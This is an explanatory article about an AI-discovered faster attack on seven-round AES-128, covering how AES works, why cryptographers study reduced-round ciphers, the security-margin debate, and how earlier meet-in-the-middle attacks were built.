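# Claude Mythos Preview's improved attack on reduced-round AES-128

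## What was announced in July 2026, and what is AES?

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a faster attack on a shortened version of AES-128, the 128-bit form of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the improvement, and Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini checked it and set it out in full in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. AES-128 scrambles data in ten passes, or rounds, and the shortened version has seven. The new attack takes 200 to 800 times less work than the best comparable attack, which Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. It does not break the full cipher and affects no deployed system. Anthropic wrote in an accompanying post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that no production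 software would have to change.

The same post also announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under consideration for a US standard. Anthropic called both results substantial research advances. The next day, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer outside the company wrote that the HAWK attack was much more important than the AES one, because it probably ends that scheme's chances of adoption. He described the AES attack as a modest gain over the 2013 work, interesting for its technique but "very much a small increment in our knowledge".

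Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and kept from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's next-best model did so twice in several hundred attempts.

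Mythos Preview had already found security flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. Those flaws came from programmers implementing sound algorithms incorrectly. The AES attack targets the mathematics of the cipher itself, so understanding it requires some knowledge of how AES is built.

### Block ciphers and keys

AES is a symmetric cipher, meaning that the sender and receiver use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It is also a block cipher, which processes data in fixed-length pieces called blocks. In *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, and the key as the parameter that selects one permutation from the family. An AES block is 128 bits (16 bytes) long.

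AES works like a library of codebooks. Each book lists all 2^128 possible 128-bit blocks with a different replacement next to each, so anyone with the right book can look up the original block from its replacement. The key determines which book is used. Even one book would be too large to print, so AES uses a compact, public recipe to compute any line of any book. Secrecy depends entirely on the key, which the two parties normally agree on beforehand and use for many blocks.

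NIST opened a public competition for AES in 1997, chose Rijndael, a design by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000, and published the specification in November 2001. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks and comes in three versions, which use keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and run for 10, 12 and 14 rounds respectively. An attacker can always try every AES-128 key in turn, which takes up to 2^128 trials. Cryptographers call this brute force, and any cleverer attack has to take less work.

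### What happens in a round

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square of four rows and four columns, which NIST calls the state. The bytes fill the square column by column, so the first four form the first column. Each round applies four steps to the state.

**Byte substitution** replaces each of the 16 bytes separately by looking it up in a fixed table of 256 entries, the S-box. No two byte values share a replacement, so the step is reversible. The designers built the table from a two-part formula. The first part treats the 256 possible bytes as the elements of a finite field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) and always get another byte. It replaces each nonzero byte with its inverse, the byte that gives 1 when the two are multiplied, and leaves zero unchanged. The second part is an affine map, which multiplies the result by a fixed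 matrix of zeros and ones and then adds a constant.

Bytes are usually written as two characters from 0–9 and a–f. In this notation, the byte 53 has the inverse ca, and the affine map turns ca into ed, so the table's entry for 53 is ed. According to Nasr and Carlini, the designers had two reasons for choosing such a tidy construction. It gives provably strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis, a family of attacks that track how a difference between two inputs travels through the cipher. It also shows that nobody picked the entries to hide a weakness. The 2026 attack exploits the same tidy construction.

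**Shifting rows.** The first row of the square stays where it is. The second moves one place to the left, the third two places and the fourth three. Bytes that fall off the left end come back on the right. The four bytes from each column are now in four different columns.

**Mixing columns.** The cipher then combines the four bytes of each column into four new ones, each of which depends on all of the old four. If a column holds a, b, c and d, its new first byte is

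2·a ⊕ 3·b ⊕ c ⊕ d

where the multiplication is that of the finite field and ⊕ stands for XOR, the operation that compares two strings of bits place by place and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The other three bytes follow the same pattern with the multipliers moved round.

**Adding the round key.** Finally, the cipher XORs the 16 bytes of the state with that round's key, called the round key, which is also 16 bytes long. XORing with the same round key again undoes this step, which is how decryption removes the key.

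NIST publishes a complete worked example, and its first column illustrates the steps. A round key addition comes at the top because AES adds one round key before the first round.

| Stage | First column of the state |
|---|---|
| Input block | 32 43 f6 a8 |
| After the opening key addition (2b 7e 15 16) | 19 3d e3 be |
| After byte substitution | d4 27 11 ae |
| After shifting rows | d4 bf 5d 30 |
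| After mixing columns | 04 66 81 e5 |
| After adding the round key (a0 fa fe 17) | a4 9c 7f f2 |

Three of the bytes change at the row shift because they come in from other columns, which is how AES spreads changes across the block. A change to one input byte affects a whole column of four bytes after one round and all 16 bytes after two.

The S-box is the only non-linear step in AES. Shifting rows and mixing columns are both linear, which means that applying them to the XOR of two states gives the same result as applying them to each state and XORing the two outputs. Adding the same round key to two states does not change the difference between them, because the key cancels out. A cipher made of these three steps alone would amount to a system of linear equations, and an attacker with a few pairs of inputs and outputs could solve it for the key. The S-box's non-linearity prevents this.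 It also obstructs attackers who follow differences through AES, because a known difference going into the S-box does not by itself determine the difference coming out.

### Round keys and the last round

AES-128 needs 11 round keys, one for the opening addition and one for each of its ten rounds. It derives them all from the 128-bit key that the users share, often called the master key. The procedure works in groups of four bytes, called words. The master key supplies the first four words, and each later word is the XOR of the word just before it and the word four places back, up to a total of 44. For every fourth word, starting with the fifth, the procedure first rotates the preceding word by one byte, sends its four bytes through the S-box and XORs in a constant that changes from round to round. In NIST's example, the master key begins 2b 7e 15 16 and ends 09 cf 4f 3c, so the fifth word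 is a0 fa fe 17, shown in the bottom row of the table.

Deriving the round keys from the master key involves no further secret, and the process is reversible, so anyone who learns one complete round key can work back to the master key. An attacker can therefore target whichever round key is easiest to recover. In practice, that tends to be one at the start or end of the cipher, next to the known inputs or outputs.

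Unlike the other nine rounds, the tenth leaves out column mixing. Nasr and Carlini follow the same convention in the version they attack. It has the opening key addition and seven rounds, and the seventh leaves out column mixing.

### The attacker and the three costs

Nasr and Carlini assume a chosen-plaintext attacker, which Anthropic describes as the most common assumption in work on ciphers like AES. A plaintext is an input block, and a ciphertext is the corresponding output. The defender holds one fixed key that the attacker does not know. The attacker can submit any plaintexts, as often as he likes, and receive their ciphertexts. His aim is to recover the key.

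This model deliberately gives the attacker a lot of power. Few real eavesdroppers can choose what their target encrypts, especially in bulk, but a cipher that resists someone who can will also resist someone who only listens. The attacker still cannot see the state between the first round and the last, time the computation or disturb the hardware. NIST warns that timing leaks and hardware disturbances can reveal the key in careless implementations, but preventing this is the responsibility of the people who build the device or write the program.

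Cryptographers describe such an attack by three quantities. The data, D, is the number of chosen plaintexts the attacker needs. The time, T, is the amount of computation, measured in encryptions. Other kinds of work have to be converted into that unit, and the conversion rate is somewhat debatable. The memory, M, is the amount of storage, which Nasr and Carlini count in 128-bit blocks.

Two crude attacks mark the extremes. Brute force needs almost no memory and only one or two plaintexts with their ciphertexts, which are enough to recognise the right key, but it takes up to 2^128 time. Alternatively, an attacker could ask for the encryption of every possible block and store the answers. This codebook would let them read anything encrypted under that key without learning the key, but it requires 2^128 data and memory. Serious attacks lie between these extremes, and much of the work in designing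 them is reducing one of time, data or memory by using more of another, for instance by storing the results of a calculation to avoid repeating it.

### Reading powers of two

All these figures are too large to write out conveniently, so researchers express them as powers of two. 2^10 is 1,024, and adding ten to the exponent multiplies the number by about a thousand, so 2^20 is about a million and 2^30 is about a billion.

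An attack that takes 2^91 steps needs 256 times fewer than one that takes 2^99, because dividing powers of two means subtracting their exponents, and 2^(99−91) = 2^8 = 256. The difference can look small because the exponents themselves differ by only about eight per cent. At the same speed, the shorter attack would do in one day what the longer one does in more than eight months.

Cryptographers call each factor of two a bit of work. Reducing an attack's work by three bits divides it by eight, and going from 2^99 to 2^91 is a reduction of eight bits. Exponents can be fractional. Half a bit is a factor of about 1.4, and 2^89.3 is roughly 1.2 times 2^89.

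The new attack has the same D as the 2013 attack, 2^105. That is about one in every eight million possible blocks, far too many to collect in practice. Just streaming that many blocks at a terabyte per second would take around 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough that appeared two days after the announcement. Nasr and Carlini improve only the time, reducing T from 2^99 in the 2013 attack to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts the work. The chance of finding the key is still about 63 per cent.

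## Why do cryptographers attack ciphers with rounds removed?

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers can show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a well-studied hard problem in mathematics. Such proofs need a clean structure, which the designers of ciphers like AES try to avoid because attackers could exploit it too. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a co-designer of the hash function BLAKE3, makes this point in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026).

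Trust in AES rests on a long record of failed attacks. *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard* attributes the consensus on the cipher to decades of work on versions with fewer rounds. If cryptographers attacked only the full ten rounds, they could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. By removing rounds, they can find the point at which attacks stop working and see how far it is from the full cipher. The difference between the number of rounds in a cipher and the number that known attacks reach is called the security margin. For AES-128 it is three rounds, since the best known attacks reach seven of the ten.

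*Make AES great again!* (Keller, Bar-On and colleagues, 2018) gives two further reasons for the practice. Attacks tend to improve, so a weakness in a shortened cipher may be an early warning about the full one. Other designs also reuse shortened ciphers as components. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013) mentions two that borrow parts of AES: the stream cipher LEX and the message authentication code Pelican-MAC.

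### A proof and an attack in the same document

Partial proofs do exist, and the designers of AES supplied one. In their proposal to the AES competition, *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, Daemen and Rijmen (1999) considered an attacker who follows a difference between two inputs along one path through the cipher. At each S-box the difference touches, it stays on the path with probability at most 2^-6. Column mixing spreads differences so well that any path through four rounds touches at least 25 S-boxes, so the whole path has probability at most 2^-150. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference, so the attacker cannot expect even one pair to follow the path.

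The same proposal also describes an attack that breaks four rounds with 512 chosen plaintexts. This attack does not follow differences along a path, so the proof does not apply to it. It is known as the Square attack because Daemen and Rijmen first published it against Square, an earlier cipher of theirs.

The attacker takes 256 plaintexts that are identical except in one byte, which takes all 256 possible values. After two rounds, all 16 bytes vary, and each still takes every value exactly once, so its XOR over the 256 states is zero. Column mixing in the third round breaks the pattern of each value appearing once, but because this step is linear, the XOR of each byte is still zero when the fourth round begins. The S-boxes of the fourth round then destroy the zero-XOR property as well.

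If the fourth round is the last, the attacker guesses one byte of the final round key, undoes the round for one byte of each ciphertext and checks whether the results XOR to zero. A wrong guess passes about once in 256 times, and a second set of 256 plaintexts usually rules it out. The attacker finds the other key bytes in the same way.

To attack five rounds, the attacker guesses four more key bytes and undoes another round at the end. To attack six, he guesses a further four at the start so that he can identify the plaintexts that will produce the right pattern after the first round. That makes nine key bytes, or 72 bits, and the work rises to 2^72. In many other reduced-round attacks, too, some regularity survives a few rounds in the middle of the cipher, and the attacker guesses enough of the key to undo the rounds around it. Each extra round requires more guessing, until the guessing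 takes as much work as trying every key.

### What counts as a break

Daemen and Rijmen described their six-round attack as infeasible with the technology of the day, but still considered it relevant because it was faster than brute force. Sun, List and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, describe the usual aim in the field as breaking as many rounds as possible with less work than brute force and less data than the full codebook. An attack on seven-round AES-128 can therefore count as a break even if nobody will ever run it.

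The comparison also assumes a single unknown key. In a related-key attack, the attacker sees encryptions under several keys that differ in ways he knows or chooses. Such attacks break more rounds of some AES versions, but cryptographers list them separately because properly built systems rarely give an attacker encryptions under related keys.

A 2011 attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 saves about two bits over brute force. If every attack faster than brute force counted as a break, the full cipher would be broken and its security margin would be zero. Cryptographers generally don't count this attack because it is an accelerated brute-force search, and later work extended the method to any cipher built from repeated rounds.

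Aumasson (2020), in *Too Much Crypto*, objects to counting operations alone because this makes attacks that need huge storage look better than they are. He imagines an attack on a 128-bit key with T = 2^100 and a memory of 2^99. Someone who could build that much storage could instead build 2^28 processors, with far less material, and search all the keys in the same time. The same objection applies to the 2013 attack on seven rounds, which has T = 2^99 and a memory of 2^90. About 540 million processors trying keys in parallel would take the same time as that attack.

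He proposes replacing the single word "break" with four grades. A cipher is "broken" only if someone could carry out the attack now or soon, for example in 2^80 steps, and "wounded" if the attack comes close enough to worry about. It is "attacked" if the attack beats brute force on paper but remains impossible in practice. The mildest grade, "analyzed", is for results that do not really beat brute force but reveal something about the cipher's structure. His example of that grade is an attack that takes 2^100 time and 2^80 memory, which is not far from the 2013 attack on seven rounds.

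### How Rijndael came to have ten rounds

Daemen and Rijmen chose the number of rounds by looking for attacks on versions of the cipher with fewer rounds, as others later did to judge that choice. They found attacks faster than brute force on up to six rounds, then added four more.

The designers of AES gave two reasons for thinking that four extra rounds were a generous margin. First, two rounds spread any change across the whole state, so four extra rounds amount to one complete scrambling at each end of the cipher. Second, an attacker usually needs a pattern that survives all but one or two of the rounds. The Square attack used a four-round pattern to break six rounds, so an attack on ten would need a pattern of about eight rounds, twice as long as the one they knew of.

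For longer keys, the designers added one round for every 32 extra key bits, which gives 12 rounds for AES-192 and 14 for AES-256. They did this mainly because an attack counts as a break if it is faster than brute force. Brute force takes longer against a longer key, so slower attacks count as breaks, and the cipher needs more rounds to resist them. The designers also noted that users could raise the number of rounds if security problems appeared.

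All this depended on the attacks known in 1999, and the figure of six was out of date before NIST chose Rijndael as the winner.

### The record on five, six and seven rounds

In 2000 Ferguson, Kelsey and colleagues, in *Improved Cryptanalysis of Rijndael*, reduced the work of the six-round attack from 2^72 to 2^44. They used all 2^32 plaintexts that differ in the four relevant bytes, which removed the need to guess four key bytes at the start. Whatever the key, these plaintexts divide into 2^24 groups of the kind the Square attack needs, so the XOR over the entire set must be zero. They guessed the remaining five key bytes, at the end, one or two at a time and merged equal intermediate results after each guess, which avoided most of the repetition.

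The record stood for more than two decades, until *Partial Sums Meet FFT*, by Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, combined this bookkeeping with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for computing many related sums at once. Attacks on six rounds are now cheap enough to run on rented servers.

Five-round AES has become even easier to break. In 2018, Keller's team reduced the data, time and memory needed to about 2^21.5 each and tested the attack on hundreds of random keys. A year later, a variant of the boomerang attack reduced the time to 2^16.5, or about 90,000 encryptions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. In this variant, the attacker can also request decryptions and choose later queries based on earlier answers. It needs 2^15 data, according to Aumasson's slides for a 2020 talk.

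Researchers have attacked seven rounds in several ways. One is the meet-in-the-middle approach, which led to the 2013 attack and now to Mythos Preview's. Another uses impossible differentials, which are differences that can never turn into certain other differences over a few rounds. If a guessed key implies that such a change took place, the guess must be wrong, and the attacker discards guesses until few are left. Hamid Mala and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2010 that takes about 2^110 encryptions. Christina Boura and colleagues refined the approach in 2018, and Leurent and Pernot refined it in 2021 using a new description of how AES derives its round keys. None of these impossible-differential attacks is as fast as the 2013 attack.

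The table lists the main single-key results and includes memory use where a figure is available. Two rows describe known-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker sees random plaintexts and their ciphertexts but cannot choose the plaintexts.

| Rounds | Year | Attack | D | T | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1998 | Square attack, Daemen and Rijmen | 2^11 | 2^40 | small |
| 5 | 2018 | Keller's team | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 | 2^21.5 |
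| 5 | 2019 | Boomerang variant | 2^15 | 2^16.5 | – |
| 6 | 1998 | Square attack, Daemen and Rijmen | 2^32 | 2^72 | 2^32 |
| 6 | 2000 | Ferguson and colleagues | 2^34.6 | 2^44 | – |
| 6 | 2018 | Keller's team, less data | 2^26 | 2^80 | 2^35 |
| 6 | 2026 | Sun and colleagues, known plaintext | 2^99.1 | 2^105.8 | 2^103.2 |
| 7 | 2000 | Ferguson and colleagues | 2^128 − 2^119 | 2^120 | 2^57 |
| 7 | 2010 | Mala and colleagues, impossible differential | 2^106 | 2^110 | – |
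| 7 | 2013 | Derbez, Fouque and Jean | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| 7 | 2013 | The same, less data | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| 7 | 2026 | Sun and colleagues, known plaintext | 2^116.5 | 2^118.1 | 2^117.5 |
| 7 | 2026 | Nasr and Carlini | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | – |

Each added round makes an attack take far more steps. The fastest attacks in the table take 2^16.5 steps on five rounds, 2^44 on six and about 2^90 on seven. On eight rounds of AES-128, no comparable attack is faster than brute force.

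The known-plaintext rows show how much these attacks gain from choosing plaintexts. A rented server can finish the fastest six-round attack that uses chosen plaintexts, but the fastest one limited to known plaintexts takes 2^105.8 steps. The earlier known-plaintext attacks on AES-128 that Sun and colleagues list reach at most six rounds. Ferguson and colleagues had described one on seven rounds in 2000, but it needed the entire codebook.

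### When did seven rounds first fall?

Nasr and Carlini credit a 2010 meet-in-the-middle attack, at 2^116, as the first to beat brute force on seven rounds of AES-128. Two attacks from 2000 may have done so earlier, depending on how strictly one reads the rules.

Ferguson and colleagues reported a time of 2^120 for seven rounds, 256 times less than brute force. But the attack uses 2^128 − 2^119 plaintexts, which is all but one in 512 of the possible blocks. An attacker with that much data already has nearly the whole codebook and hardly needs the key. If encrypting those blocks counts as part of the work, the attack also has almost no advantage over brute force. Researchers differ on whether to count it. Leurent and Pernot list the 2013 attack with a time of 2^105, equal to the number of plaintexts it uses, while Nasr and Carlini give 2^99.

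Gilbert and Minier's attack in *A collisions attack on the 7-rounds Rijndael* (2000) needs only 2^32 plaintexts, which is a realistic amount. Their method for 128-bit keys still tries every key, but it uses a precomputed table of up to 2^96 entries to make each trial slightly faster than one encryption. The method may fail for about half of all keys. They called it "marginally faster" than exhaustive search, and their abstract mentions only the longer keys.

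By the bare definition, seven rounds were broken in 2000. The 2010 date makes sense only if an attack must be clearly faster than brute force and use much less data than the full codebook. The 2010 attack was not the fastest of its year either, since Mala's team had one with a time complexity of about 2^110. If seven rounds were broken in 2000, the margin shrank from four rounds to three before AES became a standard, and it has stayed there for 26 years.

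### Faster attacks and further attacks

The new attack makes seven rounds easier to break but does not extend to eight, so the margin stays at three rounds. A much larger improvement in 2000 cut the six-round attack from 2^72 to 2^44, making it about 270 million times faster. The margin shrank then only because seven-round attacks appeared alongside that improvement.

Making an attack faster does not easily extend it to another round. Ferguson and colleagues describe the most direct way to extend the original six-round attack to seven, which is to guess all 16 bytes of the last round key. This adds 128 bits of guessing and raises the work from 2^72 to 2^200, which is still less than brute force for a 256-bit key. For a 128-bit key, the extra guessing alone takes as much work as trying every key, so speeding up the six-round attack is not enough and an attacker needs a new idea. An attack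 on eight rounds of AES-128 would be a bigger advance than any speed-up on seven, even if it ran only slightly faster than brute force.

The margin is a rough measure. It counts all rounds equally, although the last rounds an attacker reaches are far harder to break than the first. It also depends on how much effort people have put into attacking the cipher. Aumasson regards most reduced-round attacks as good news for a cipher's designers, because capable people spent time on the full version and could only break a weaker one. He thinks the worst case is a cipher with no published attacks, because it may be that nobody has looked for one. AES has been studied more than almost any other cipher, so its three-round margin is stronger evidence of security than the same margin would be in a new design.

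### How much margin is enough?

In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson argued that many ciphers have more rounds than they need. Designers who enter a competition set the number high because an embarrassing attack could eliminate their cipher. Once the design becomes a standard, there is little pressure to lower the number, because few people have both the expertise to question it and much to gain from faster encryption. He proposed nine rounds for AES-128, ten for AES-192 and eleven for AES-256, which would make them between 1.1 and 1.3 times faster. He proposed much deeper cuts for other algorithms, from 20 rounds to 8 for the stream cipher ChaCha and from 24 to 10 for the hash standard SHA-3.

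The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had worked on the 2000 attacks with Ferguson, had taken the opposite view a decade earlier. In *Another New AES Attack* (2009), he wrote that if n rounds of a cipher can be broken, it should have 2n or 3n. He suggested 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256. He was responding to a set of related-key attacks on AES-256, including a practical one on ten rounds. He acknowledged that these attacks did not apply to 128-bit keys, and called the margin of AES-128 "more than enough" for the foreseeable future.

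Much of the disagreement is about which attackers to plan for. One of the attacks Schneier described breaks eleven rounds of AES-256 in 2^70 steps if the attacker has suitably related keys. Aumasson later proposed that same number of rounds for AES-256. He knew of the related-key attacks but gave them little weight, because they assume powers that attackers seldom have against real systems. Someone who wants a cipher to stay safe even in badly designed systems would have to reject his figure for AES-256, though not necessarily the one for AES-128.

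In *6 years after too much crypto*, Aumasson (2025) reviewed his proposals and judged that all of them had held up. He found no meaningful progress against AES, where practical attacks still reach only six rounds. His ChaCha results are less reassuring than his verdict, because the best attack on seven rounds improved from 2^238 steps to 2^148 in a period when he had expected attacks to level off. The eight rounds he recommends remain unbroken, but ChaCha's designer, Daniel J. Bernstein, considers them too risky.

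Some programmers have taken the advice where they don't have to follow a standard. A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that the random number generators of the programming languages Go and Rust use ChaCha with 8 and 12 rounds, respectively. Aumasson no longer expects AES itself to change, because modern processors run it so fast in hardware that dropping one round would bring no meaningful gain.

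Three days after Anthropic's announcement, he wrote that the new attack was no surprise and that language models would not disprove his conjectures. He has a point about the round count, since a nine-round AES-128 would have the same two-round margin before and after the attack.

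## How did the best earlier attack on seven rounds work?

The 2013 attack that Mythos Preview improved was the third in a series. Two researchers in Turkey published the first in 2008, but it needed far too many computing resources to be used against a 128-bit key. Two later teams reduced the resources needed, mostly by finding information the attacker could do without.

### Meeting in the middle

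Suppose a cipher encrypts each block twice, under two independent 56-bit keys. Trying every combination of keys would take 2^112 trials. An attacker who has one plaintext and its ciphertext can instead encrypt the plaintext under every possible first key and store the 2^56 results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the ciphertext under every possible second key and looks up each result. The correct pair of keys produces a match because both calculations give the same middle value. Some wrong pairs also match by chance, and the attacker can rule them out with one or two more plaintexts and their ciphertexts. The search takes about 2^57 encryptions and decryptions and needs a very large table.

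The attacks on AES use the table differently because AES does not split into two halves with separate small keys. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, describes a plan that all attacks in this family share, including Gilbert and Minier's from 2000. The attacker divides the cipher into a beginning, a middle and an end. In the attacks described here, these are the first round, the next four rounds and the last two.

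Before collecting any data, the attacker computes a table of every way the four middle rounds can transform a certain kind of input, under any key. He then guesses a few key bytes in the outer rounds, uses them to work out what went into the middle rounds and what came out, and checks whether the table contains that transformation. The guess is almost certainly right if it does and certainly wrong if it does not.

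### What four rounds can do to one byte

The attacker starts with 256 states that differ in a single byte, as in the Square attack. The attacker passes them through four rounds and records one particular byte of each result, in order of the input byte. This gives a sequence of 256 bytes, and there are 2^2048 possible sequences of that length.

In 2008 Demirci and Selçuk, in *A Meet-in-the-Middle Attack on 8-Round AES*, proved that at most 2^200 of them can occur, because 25 bytes determine the whole sequence. One can see where the 25 come from by following the varying byte through the rounds:

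- In the first of the four rounds, the byte goes through the S-box and then spreads to a column of four bytes. Each of the four is a multiple of the S-box output plus a constant that depends on the key and the fixed bytes. That makes 4 constants.
- In the next round, shifting rows sends these four bytes to four different columns. Each of the 16 bytes of the new state therefore depends on only one of them, plus another constant. That makes 16 more.
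- The output byte after the fourth round depends on four bytes from the third, each of which includes one key byte. That adds 4.
- The fourth round adds a final key byte to the output, which brings the total to 25.

Gilbert and Minier had already made the same count for three rounds and found nine bytes. The fourth round combines four of these three-round outputs and adds a key byte, which gives 4 × 9 + 1 = 37 bytes. Twelve of these are duplicates, because the four constants from the first round are the same in all four outputs.

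The table holds 2^200 of the 2^2048 possible sequences, so a random sequence has a chance of about 2^-1848 of being in it. A wrong key guess therefore practically never passes the test.

### Reaching the middle from outside

Nasr and Carlini first explain the test on a five-round cipher, where the attacker has to guess only two key bytes. He uses one, from the opening key, to work out the order of the 256 inputs, and the other, from the last round key, to undo the last round for the byte he is watching. There are 65,536 combinations of the two bytes, and only the right one produces a sequence that is in the table.

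The seven-round attack has an extra round at each end and needs more guesses. As in the six-round Square attack, the attacker first guesses four bytes of the opening key to pick 256 plaintexts that will differ in exactly one byte after the first round. He picks them from the 2^32 plaintexts that differ only in the same four byte positions. He also guesses one byte of the next round key to learn the order of the inputs to the middle rounds.

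At the other end, he has the ciphertexts and wants one byte of the state as it enters the sixth round. Undoing the seventh round for the relevant four bytes takes four bytes of the last round key. The sixth round seems to need four more, because of its column mixing. But mixing is linear, so the attacker can undo it before he removes the key. Only one combination of the four key bytes then matters:

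14·a ⊕ 11·b ⊕ 13·c ⊕ 9·d

Here a, b, c and d are the key bytes of the column, multiplied as in column mixing. Their combined value is a single byte, which we call the sixth-round key byte. Once the attacker has removed it, only the sixth-round S-box remains between the result and the byte in the table.

The basic 2008 attack therefore guesses ten key bytes, five at the start and five at the end. Orhun Kara, who reviewed Demirci and Selçuk's paper, found a way to avoid guessing the sixth-round key byte, which left nine bytes and reduced the number of guesses from 2^80 to 2^72. Nasr and Carlini also count nine in their summary of the attack, but they include the sixth-round key byte and leave out the one that determines the order.

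The part of the attack that involves the target takes fairly little work, with 2^32 chosen plaintexts and 2^72 guesses. But Demirci and Selçuk estimate that the table takes 2^208 evaluations to compute and 2^206 blocks to store. Computing it is less work than brute-forcing a 256-bit key, but far more than brute-forcing a 128-bit one.

They also described a way to save memory by storing only part of the table and repeating the search with fresh plaintexts. If the attacker keeps one entry in a thousand and repeats the search a thousand times, he has a 63 per cent chance of finding a match for the right key. Four thousand repetitions raise the chance to 98 per cent. This made the attack work against seven rounds of AES-192, but still not against seven rounds of AES-128.

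### Ignoring the order

*Improved Single-Key Attacks on 8-round AES* (Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, 2010) is mainly about the versions of AES with longer keys, but two of the techniques it introduced also made the attack faster than brute force on AES-128.

One of them removes the need to guess the key byte that determines the order of the outputs. The cipher XORs this byte into the varying byte just before the middle rounds. Because this changes only the order, an attacker who does not know the key byte still has the right 256 outputs, but does not know which input each belongs to.

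A sequence of four numbers shows how this works. Suppose the outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 2, 9 and 2, and the unknown key value is also between 0 and 3. XORing it into the inputs produces one of four orders:

| Unknown key value | Outputs as the attacker sees them | The same outputs, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 2, 9, 2 | 2, 2, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 2, 7, 2, 9 | 2, 2, 7, 9 |
| 2 | 9, 2, 7, 2 | 2, 2, 7, 9 |
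| 3 | 2, 9, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 7, 9 |

The last column, which represents a multiset (a collection in which repeats count but order does not), is always the same. If the table stores multisets instead of ordered sequences, the attacker can look up what he sees without knowing the key value. That value is a byte with 256 possibilities, so he makes 256 times fewer guesses.

The multiset works as a fingerprint, a short value that the attacker computes from a sequence and uses to look it up. Discarding the order loses information, but enough remains for the lookup. Derbez and colleagues calculate that there are about 2^506 multisets of 256 bytes, far more than any of the tables contain. A multiset also takes less space, fitting into 512 bits, or four AES blocks, instead of the sixteen blocks an ordered sequence needs.

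The 2010 attack also stores differences instead of the output bytes. The attacker picks one of the 256 messages as a reference and XORs its output byte with the output byte of each of the others. The last of the 25 parameters is a key byte that the cipher XORs into all 256 output bytes, so it cancels out of the differences and 24 parameters remain.

### Pairs that restrict the middle state

Even 24 parameters have 2^192 combinations. Dunkelman and colleagues reduced this number by making sure the reference message has a particular kind of partner.

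Sixteen of the 24 parameters make up the complete state of the reference message as it enters the third of the four middle rounds. Without further information, this state can take 2^128 values. Now suppose that a second message differs from the reference in only one byte at the start of the middle rounds and only one byte at the end. In between, the difference grows to four bytes, then to all 16, and then shrinks to four.

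This pattern allows at most 2^64 combinations of a difference entering the 16 S-boxes in the middle and a difference leaving them. Going forward, the difference passes through only four S-boxes before it spreads across the whole state, so at most 2^32 differences can enter the middle S-boxes. Going backward from the end, it also passes through only four, so at most 2^32 differences can leave them.

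For each S-box, these two differences together nearly determine the actual value of the byte. For any nonzero input difference, 129 of the 256 output differences never occur, 126 occur for exactly two values of the input byte, and one occurs for four. On average, a combination of input and output difference leaves one possible value. The same holds for all 16 bytes, so the 2^64 combinations correspond to about 2^64 middle states instead of 2^128.

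The other eight parameters can still take 2^64 values, which makes 2^128 combinations in all. Either message of the pair can act as the reference, so each set of inputs appears twice, and the table needs 2^127 multisets.

The saving requires more data, because the attacker has to find such a pair without seeing the middle of the cipher. He again encrypts groups of 2^32 plaintexts that take every value in four bytes. Each group contains about 2^63 pairs. If a pair follows the pattern, its two ciphertexts agree in 12 of their 16 bytes, which happens by chance for only one in 2^96 pairs. The attacker discards every pair whose ciphertexts don't agree in those bytes, so he needs about 2^33 groups to have one pair left.

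A pair that passes this filter is right only if its difference also shrinks from four bytes to one in the first round and, working backward from the ciphertext, does the same in the sixth. Each happens with probability 2^-24, so only about one surviving pair in 2^48 is right. The attacker needs 2^81 groups, or 2^113 chosen plaintexts, to expect one right pair.

The attacker cannot tell which of the 2^48 surviving pairs is the right one, so he tests them all against the table. One right pair is enough, because he can identify it using the table. In a conventional differential attack, he would need several right pairs and would count how many pairs were consistent with each key.

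A table of 2^127 multisets takes up 2^129 blocks, which is still too large for an attack on a 128-bit key. To reduce the memory needed, Dunkelman and colleagues used the same kind of tradeoff as in 2008, storing only part of the table and using more data. When data, time and memory are balanced, each is 2^116.

### Ten bytes instead of 24

Dunkelman and colleagues had let the eight remaining parameter bytes take every value. Four of them are key bytes, which the attacker does not know and cannot set to constants. Derbez and colleagues noticed that the pattern of differences restricting the middle state also restricts these eight bytes, so the attacker can list only the combinations that can occur.

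They showed that ten bytes are enough to generate all 24 parameters. Five of these are the one-byte difference at the start of the pattern and the values of the four state bytes it spreads to. From them, the attacker can compute the exact difference entering the 16 S-boxes in the middle. The other five are the corresponding bytes at the end of the pattern, and the attacker works backward from them to the exact difference leaving those S-boxes. The S-box property then gives the middle state, and the remaining parameters follow. The technique comes from research on hash functions, where it is called a rebound attack.

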